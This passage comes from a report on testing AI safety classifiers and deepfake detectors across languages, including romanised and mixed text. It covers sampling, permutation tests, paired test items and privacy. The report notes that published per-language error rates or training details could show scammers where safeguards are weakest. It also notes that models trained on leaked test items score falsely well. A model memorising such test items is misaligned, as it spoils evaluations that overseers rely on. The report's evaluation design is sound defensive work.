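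A test set can show that the model misses 60% of the Swahili scams in the set and 15% of the English ones, but measuring the miss rate for the scams that people in Mombasa actually received last month requires a panel of consenting users. Panel members would turn on Scam Alert and its log, which records the result of each analysis and the model version. People who know the local scams would then label the messages, including those the model didn't flag.

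Labelling everything would be slow, but auditors can label every flagged message and a random sample of the rest. For example, imagine that a panel receives 10,000 messages from strangers. The model flags 150, and 60 of these turn out to be scams. The auditors then label 1,000 of the 9,850 unflagged messages and find four scams, so they estimate that the model missed about 39 in total:

4 × (9,850 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 39

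miss rate ≈ 39 ÷ (39 + 60) ≈ 40%

Four scams are too few for a precise estimate. With ordinary sampling error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 63%. Comparing languages would require several times as many labelled messages in each one, and a few hundred volunteers might not receive enough scams. A test set could be added to supply plenty of scams for comparing languages, and the panel would show whether those scams resembled real ones.

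Privacy is harder to protect here than in the Indian donation studies. Scams from strangers often arrive in one-to-one chats, and an audit of those chats would also capture messages from new neighbours, job applicants and people who have the wrong number, none of whom have consented. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by letting panel members label messages on their own phones and send back only counts. But members would overlook the scams that had fooled them, so the audit would underestimate the miss rate. As a compromise, trained annotators could review a small random sample on the member's phone, with the member present, and take away only the labels.

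## What current safety tests leave out and how a better test is built

Testing a classifier such as Scam Alert in Swahili or romanised Hindi requires labelled scam messages in those forms, and almost none exist outside a few languages. AI companies' published tests don't fill this gap because they provide little information about how a model behaves in each language. A better test needs enough suitable messages, since a small test can show differences in performance between languages that are due to chance.

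### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

AI companies report their safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven are in the two best-resourced classes of Joshi and colleagues' classification. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot), the model avoided helping with 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which uses a system prompt, it avoided helping with 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

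Publishing both kinds of error is good practice, but each figure combines all seven languages. If every language had the same number of requests, an overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in each language, or 3% in six languages and more than 19% in the seventh. The combined figure for Claude.ai is more reassuring because only 0.47% of answers failed. Even if every failure was in one language, that language's rate would be about 3.3%, or higher if it had fewer requests than the others. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests per language.

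OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The company compares results by type of harm and does not name the languages used. The conversations may well include several, since people write to ChatGPT in many languages.

The table compares these two tests with two research collections from earlier sections.

| Test | Languages | Input | Mixed or romanised text | Origin of the items | Results by language |
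|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmful requests | 7 | Text | Not stated | Not stated | No, one combined figure |
| OpenAI, challenging conversations | Not stated | Text, with images in a separate test | Not stated | Based on real conversations | No, by type of harm |
| MultiJail | 10 | Text | None | Translated from English | Yes |
| HateCheck and its counterparts | 11 | Text | Romanised Hindi | Native speakers wrote or checked them | Yes |

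"Not stated" means that outsiders can't check a model's safety in a given language. It isn't evidence that the model is unsafe, because the companies may have run other tests without publishing them. The rates may also be out of date, because both models have successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later.

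Tests of deepfake detectors have similar gaps. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should reflect compressed files and many languages. Their benchmark, built by Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, includes 40,000 audio clips, made up of 250 from each of 40 voice generators and three altered copies of every clip. The alterations were random noise, background sounds and a change of speed, but not compression. The sentences come from VCTK, a collection of English speech, and half of the clips last less than about 2.6 seconds, much shorter than most voice notes.

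All 40,000 clips are fake, so a tester can't use them to measure how often a detector flags genuine speech. That would require the collection's smaller set of real cases from WITNESS. This set has a third label, "inconsistent", for files that experts could not judge because of poor quality, heavy compression or an unfamiliar language. A test that keeps these files can measure whether a detector gives confident answers about files that experts could not judge.

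### A protocol for comparing languages

Sabadin and colleagues propose a protocol in which native speakers write or check the items, and each harmful item has a harmless counterpart that looks as similar as possible. HateCheck shows why the choice of counterparts matters. It includes the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and a hateful sentence that uses "queer" as an insult. In the 2021 HateCheck paper, four systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. A test with only swearing among its harmless items would not have revealed these errors.

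Some harmful items should contain no suspicious words, so that a system can't pass by recognising vocabulary. For example, praise, small talk and questions about a child's day can be part of grooming. The test should also include mixed and romanised text for communities that write that way.

For each language, the tester publishes the miss rate, the false-positive rate and the number of items behind them. The tester also compares the system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same items, and the system meets the standard in that language if its AUC is not reliably lower. Sabadin and colleagues prefer this to a fixed pass mark because some items are hard for people too. But confusing items or careless annotators also lower the standard, as probably happened with the French sentences in the eleven-language test.

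Testers should also say who labelled the items, how the annotators relate to the community and how they settled disagreements. In one experiment that Sabadin and colleagues cite, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning the dialect its writer probably spoke. A different group of annotators, or different instructions, could therefore change a system's measured error rate even if the system stayed the same.

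The eleven-language test did not meet all these requirements because its harmful and harmless items were not matched pairs. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset in any language with contrast cases for grooming, coercion or scams. The protocol is still a proposal for the harms most common in private chats.

### WITNESS's criteria for deepfake detectors

Low error rates are little use to a fact-checker who can't afford a detector or understand its results. WITNESS's *Response to NIST’s AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025), a submission to the US standards agency, therefore sets out six criteria for judging detectors. It gives no pass marks or sample sizes, but a tester could measure each criterion in a way like this:

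| Criterion | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Works on real-world media | Error rates on noisy files sent through messaging apps |
| Gives results that people can understand | Share of fact-checkers who interpret a result correctly |
| Is accessible to its intended users | Price, interface languages and performance on a slow connection |
| Is fair to different groups | Error rates by language, accent and skin tone |
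| Stays reliable over time | Error rates on new generators, and on old cases after each update |
| Fits into wider verification work | Accuracy and speed of people using the tool, compared with the tool alone |

The last two rows draw on suggestions by anlen and Wojciak, whose cases show why the criteria go beyond accuracy. A fact-checker could not use one voice recognition tool because it required Python programming. Others had trouble interpreting confidence scores. In Ghana, a detector wrongly flagged a recording of the president before an election, but the human experts reviewing the result caught the error. A test of the detector alone would have recorded the error and missed the experts' correction.

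The criteria can also conflict. Users need to know which languages and file types a detector was trained on, but details about its training data could help someone evade it. anlen and Wojciak recommend publishing a general description of the training data and the tool's limits, but not the specific patterns it looks for. They also want developers to withdraw tools they no longer maintain, since an outdated detector may classify new kinds of fakes as genuine.

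### How large a gap chance produces

Sabadin and colleagues want the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages to be a headline result, but the gap is easy to misread. Suppose a classifier misses exactly 10% of harmful messages in every language. If a test has 100 harmful messages per language, some languages will have seven misses and others 13, purely by chance. The typical variation, or standard deviation, is

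√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

Even if the classifier works equally well in all ten languages, the highest and lowest results will on average be about 3.08 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected gap is 3.08 × 3, or about 9.2 points.

Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure by simulating 20,000 such tests. The table gives their expected gaps, in percentage points, for other test sizes. The true error rate is 10% throughout.

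| Languages compared | 50 items each | 100 items each | 200 items each | 400 items each | 800 items each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Halving the expected gap takes four times as many test items. Adding languages widens the expected gap, so a product may seem less fair after its developer expands the test from five languages to 20, even if the product has not changed.

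### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

Researchers often use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the best and worst languages. For each language, they draw 100 results at random from the 100 they have, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate the gap and repeat the process thousands of times. The bootstrap interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of these gaps.

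This works well for an average but not for the gap between the highest and lowest values. That gap can never be negative, and with ten languages it is almost never zero, so the interval lies above zero even if the classifier performs equally well in every language.

Resampling also adds a second round of chance variation. In the example, the test results vary by 3 points around the true rate of 10%. Resampling varies them by about 3 points again, which brings the total to √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The average gap after resampling would be about 3.08 × 4.2, or 13 points, even though the true gap is zero.

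In the simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, 95% bootstrap intervals should have included the true gap in 95% of tests. They included it in only 64% to 76% of tests when the gap was 10 points, and never when it was zero.

### How a permutation test works

A permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if the classifier worked equally well in every language. The tester pools the results from all the languages, each marked only "caught" or "missed", then shuffles them, gives each language as many results as it had before and calculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the average gap is what we would expect from chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, so a small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

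Sabadin and colleagues ran this test on the larger Qwen3Guard, with these results in percentage points:

| Type of error | Observed gap | Gap expected from chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| Implicit hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 | Under 0.001 |

The differences in false alarms among the eleven languages were no larger than chance would produce, so they don't support a ranking. The differences in missed hate were far larger.

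Chance alone could produce a gap as large as 23.5 points because each language's roughly 140 hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates. Sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers shuffled whole templates instead of single sentences. This made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences. Because that gap shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, the 140 sentences provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones (140 ÷ 1.7²).

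The protocol also reports the excess, which is the observed gap minus the gap expected from chance. The excess isn't an estimate of the true gap. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of messages in nine languages and 40% in the tenth, with 100 items in each. The lowest observed miss rate among the nine will average about 5.5%, so the observed gap will be about 34.5 points. Shuffling will produce a gap of about 10 points, leaving an excess of about 24. The true gap is 30 points, which is smaller than the observed gap but larger than the excess.

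It therefore helps to publish the miss rate of the worst-served language separately. Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting it with a Wilson interval, a range for a percentage that still makes sense when errors are rare. If a system makes no errors on 100 items, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. But the worst result is partly bad luck. If all ten languages had a true miss rate of 10%, the worst would appear to have a rate of about 14.6% on average. Retesting that language with new items would correct for this.

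### How many items a test needs

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a test with about 200 items per language has a four-in-five chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20% when the others have a rate of 10%. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800 items per language. These numbers hardly change as the number of languages rises from five to 20.

Suppose a test covers ten languages, with 200 items in each. If all ten had the same true error rate, chance would produce a gap of more than about 10 points between the highest and lowest measured rates in one test in 20, so a larger gap counts as evidence of unequal service. If one language's true error rate is 10 points higher than the others', the measured gap averages about 13 points, because chance usually pushes the lowest of the other nine measured rates below its true value. Most tests then exceed the 10-point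 threshold, but some fall short. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items, because chance variation must also halve.

The tester needs 200 items in each language for every result reported separately. Measuring both misses and false alarms takes 200 harmful and 200 harmless items, and reporting fake job offers separately from fake prizes takes 200 of each. Higher error rates also vary more, so if the other languages have a miss rate of 40%, the tester needs roughly twice as many items to detect a 10-point difference.

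### An example with scam messages in three languages

A test of Scam Alert could use English, Hindi and Marathi, an Indian language with about 83 million native speakers. Hindi and Marathi share the Devanagari script, and people also type both in Latin letters. The test would therefore compare five forms: English, Hindi in each script, and Marathi in each script.

The testers start with 200 scam scenarios, perhaps based on messages sent to tiplines, and give native speakers notes for each one. In one scenario, a stranger claims to be the recipient's nephew, says he has a new number and asks for money for a hospital bill. In its harmless counterpart, a real nephew with a new number asks his aunt to pay him back for cinema tickets and suggests that she call his old number first. The native speakers write each conversation as they would type it on a phone, and half of the romanised conversations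 mix in English. The shared notes keep the conversations comparable across languages without translation.

| Form | Scam conversations | Harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 200 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 200 | 200 |
| Hindi, romanised | 200 | 200 |
| Marathi, Devanagari | 200 | 200 |
| Marathi, romanised | 200 | 200 |

Three other native speakers label each conversation, seeing only what the model sees. If they can't tell the real nephew from the scammer, the testers report that conversation separately instead of counting it as the model's mistake. Dropping every difficult conversation would make the test too easy.

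The results might look like these invented figures, with Wilson intervals in brackets.

| Form | Scams missed | Harmless messages flagged | Model's AUC | Native speakers' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% (7–15%) | 8% (5–13%) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 14% (10–20%) | 9% (6–14%) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Hindi, romanised | 30% (24–37%) | 6% (3–10%) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Marathi, Devanagari | 18% (13–24%) | 10% (7–15%) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
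| Marathi, romanised | 38% (32–45%) | 7% (4–11%) | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The gap in missed scams is 28 points, and chance would produce about 7 if the results were independent. The gap in false alarms is 4 points, about what chance would produce. Each scenario appears in all five forms, so the testers would shuffle the results only among the five versions of the same scenario. An unusually difficult scenario then affects every form equally.

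The two romanised forms have fairly similar miss rates but need different fixes. In romanised Hindi, the model ranks messages about as well as a native speaker can judge them, so a lower threshold should catch many more scams without many more false alarms. In romanised Marathi, the model ranks messages poorly, so Meta would have to improve it, probably with more examples.

A false-positive rate of 7% on deliberately confusing messages is a poor guide to the rate in everyday use. To estimate the everyday rate, the testers need ordinary first messages from strangers, such as delivery drivers and people with the wrong number. If the model flagged none of 3,000 such messages, the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%.

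Testers could also use the same scenarios to evaluate deepfake detectors. Volunteers would record the messages and allow the testers to clone their voices saying the same words. The testers would send both versions through WhatsApp before analysing them. The real and cloned recordings would then have the same speakers, words and compression, so fewer differences unrelated to AI could affect a detector's results.

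### Cost, privacy and the people who write the items

The example needs 2,000 conversations. If each one takes ten minutes to write and three people each spend two minutes labelling it, the work takes a little over 500 hours. Each additional form would add just over 100 hours. This is affordable for a large AI company but expensive for a fact-checking organisation. A cheaper first round with 50 items in each cell could detect differences of about 20 points, and testers could then spend the rest of their money on the forms that did worst.

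Companies have little reason to pay for a test that may embarrass them. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want regulators to require companies to report test results for each language in their risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. They also urge platforms to ask suppliers for error rates by language, and funders to pay for shared test sets that no single company controls. Shared test sets would help most with languages too small to interest any one company.

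Written scenarios expose nobody's private chats, which is a strong argument for starting with them, but their writers may produce tidier and more typical scams than real criminals do. A small panel of consenting users, like the one described in the previous section, could show whether the model misses real scams at a similar rate. As Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge, a system that judges behaviour across a conversation has to analyse more private speech than one that judges single messages, so a good test result would not settle whether people should accept such a system.

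Scam messages are unlikely to distress most annotators, but hate speech and grooming messages can. The problem is worse in a language with few speakers, where the same few people may have to read everything. Testers can limit how much each person reads, let people refuse particular subjects, and pay for counselling. Anthropic requires the companies that supply its crowd workers to follow its wellness standards. In a small community, publishing an annotator's age, town and dialect may also be enough to identify them. Publishing such details only for the group as a whole would reduce this risk.

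### Keeping test items out of training

Once a test is public, its items can end up in a model's training data, as may have happened with HateCheck. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Roca and colleagues keep their deepfake collection small to make it less useful for training, and plan to update it regularly. They admit they can't stop developers from training on it, and advise organisations that want to buy a detector not to rely on the collection.

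Testers can publish half of the items and keep the other half secret. Others can then criticise the public items and repeat the test, while the secret items give a fairer score. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably learned from those items. The split should be random, because otherwise one half may be easier. OpenAI uses a related method in its jailbreak tests, where half of the prompts come from an attacker model that the company did not use to produce training data.

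Test prompts are harder to keep secret with a commercial chatbot than with Scam Alert, because testers have to send them to the company's servers. Testers would need a contract that forbids the company from keeping the prompts or training on them, or they would have to replace the prompts after each test.

Tests need new items because scammers change their stories and people change how they write. If every item changed at once, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test. Replacing a quarter of the items each year would leave enough old ones for comparison, as long as those stayed secret.

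Publishing error rates by language could also help scammers by showing them where a safeguard is weakest. But scammers can already learn much of this by noticing which messages get replies, while the people they target have no similar way to find out. A tester could give the company a few months to fix a serious weakness before publishing the result, as security researchers often do with software flaws.
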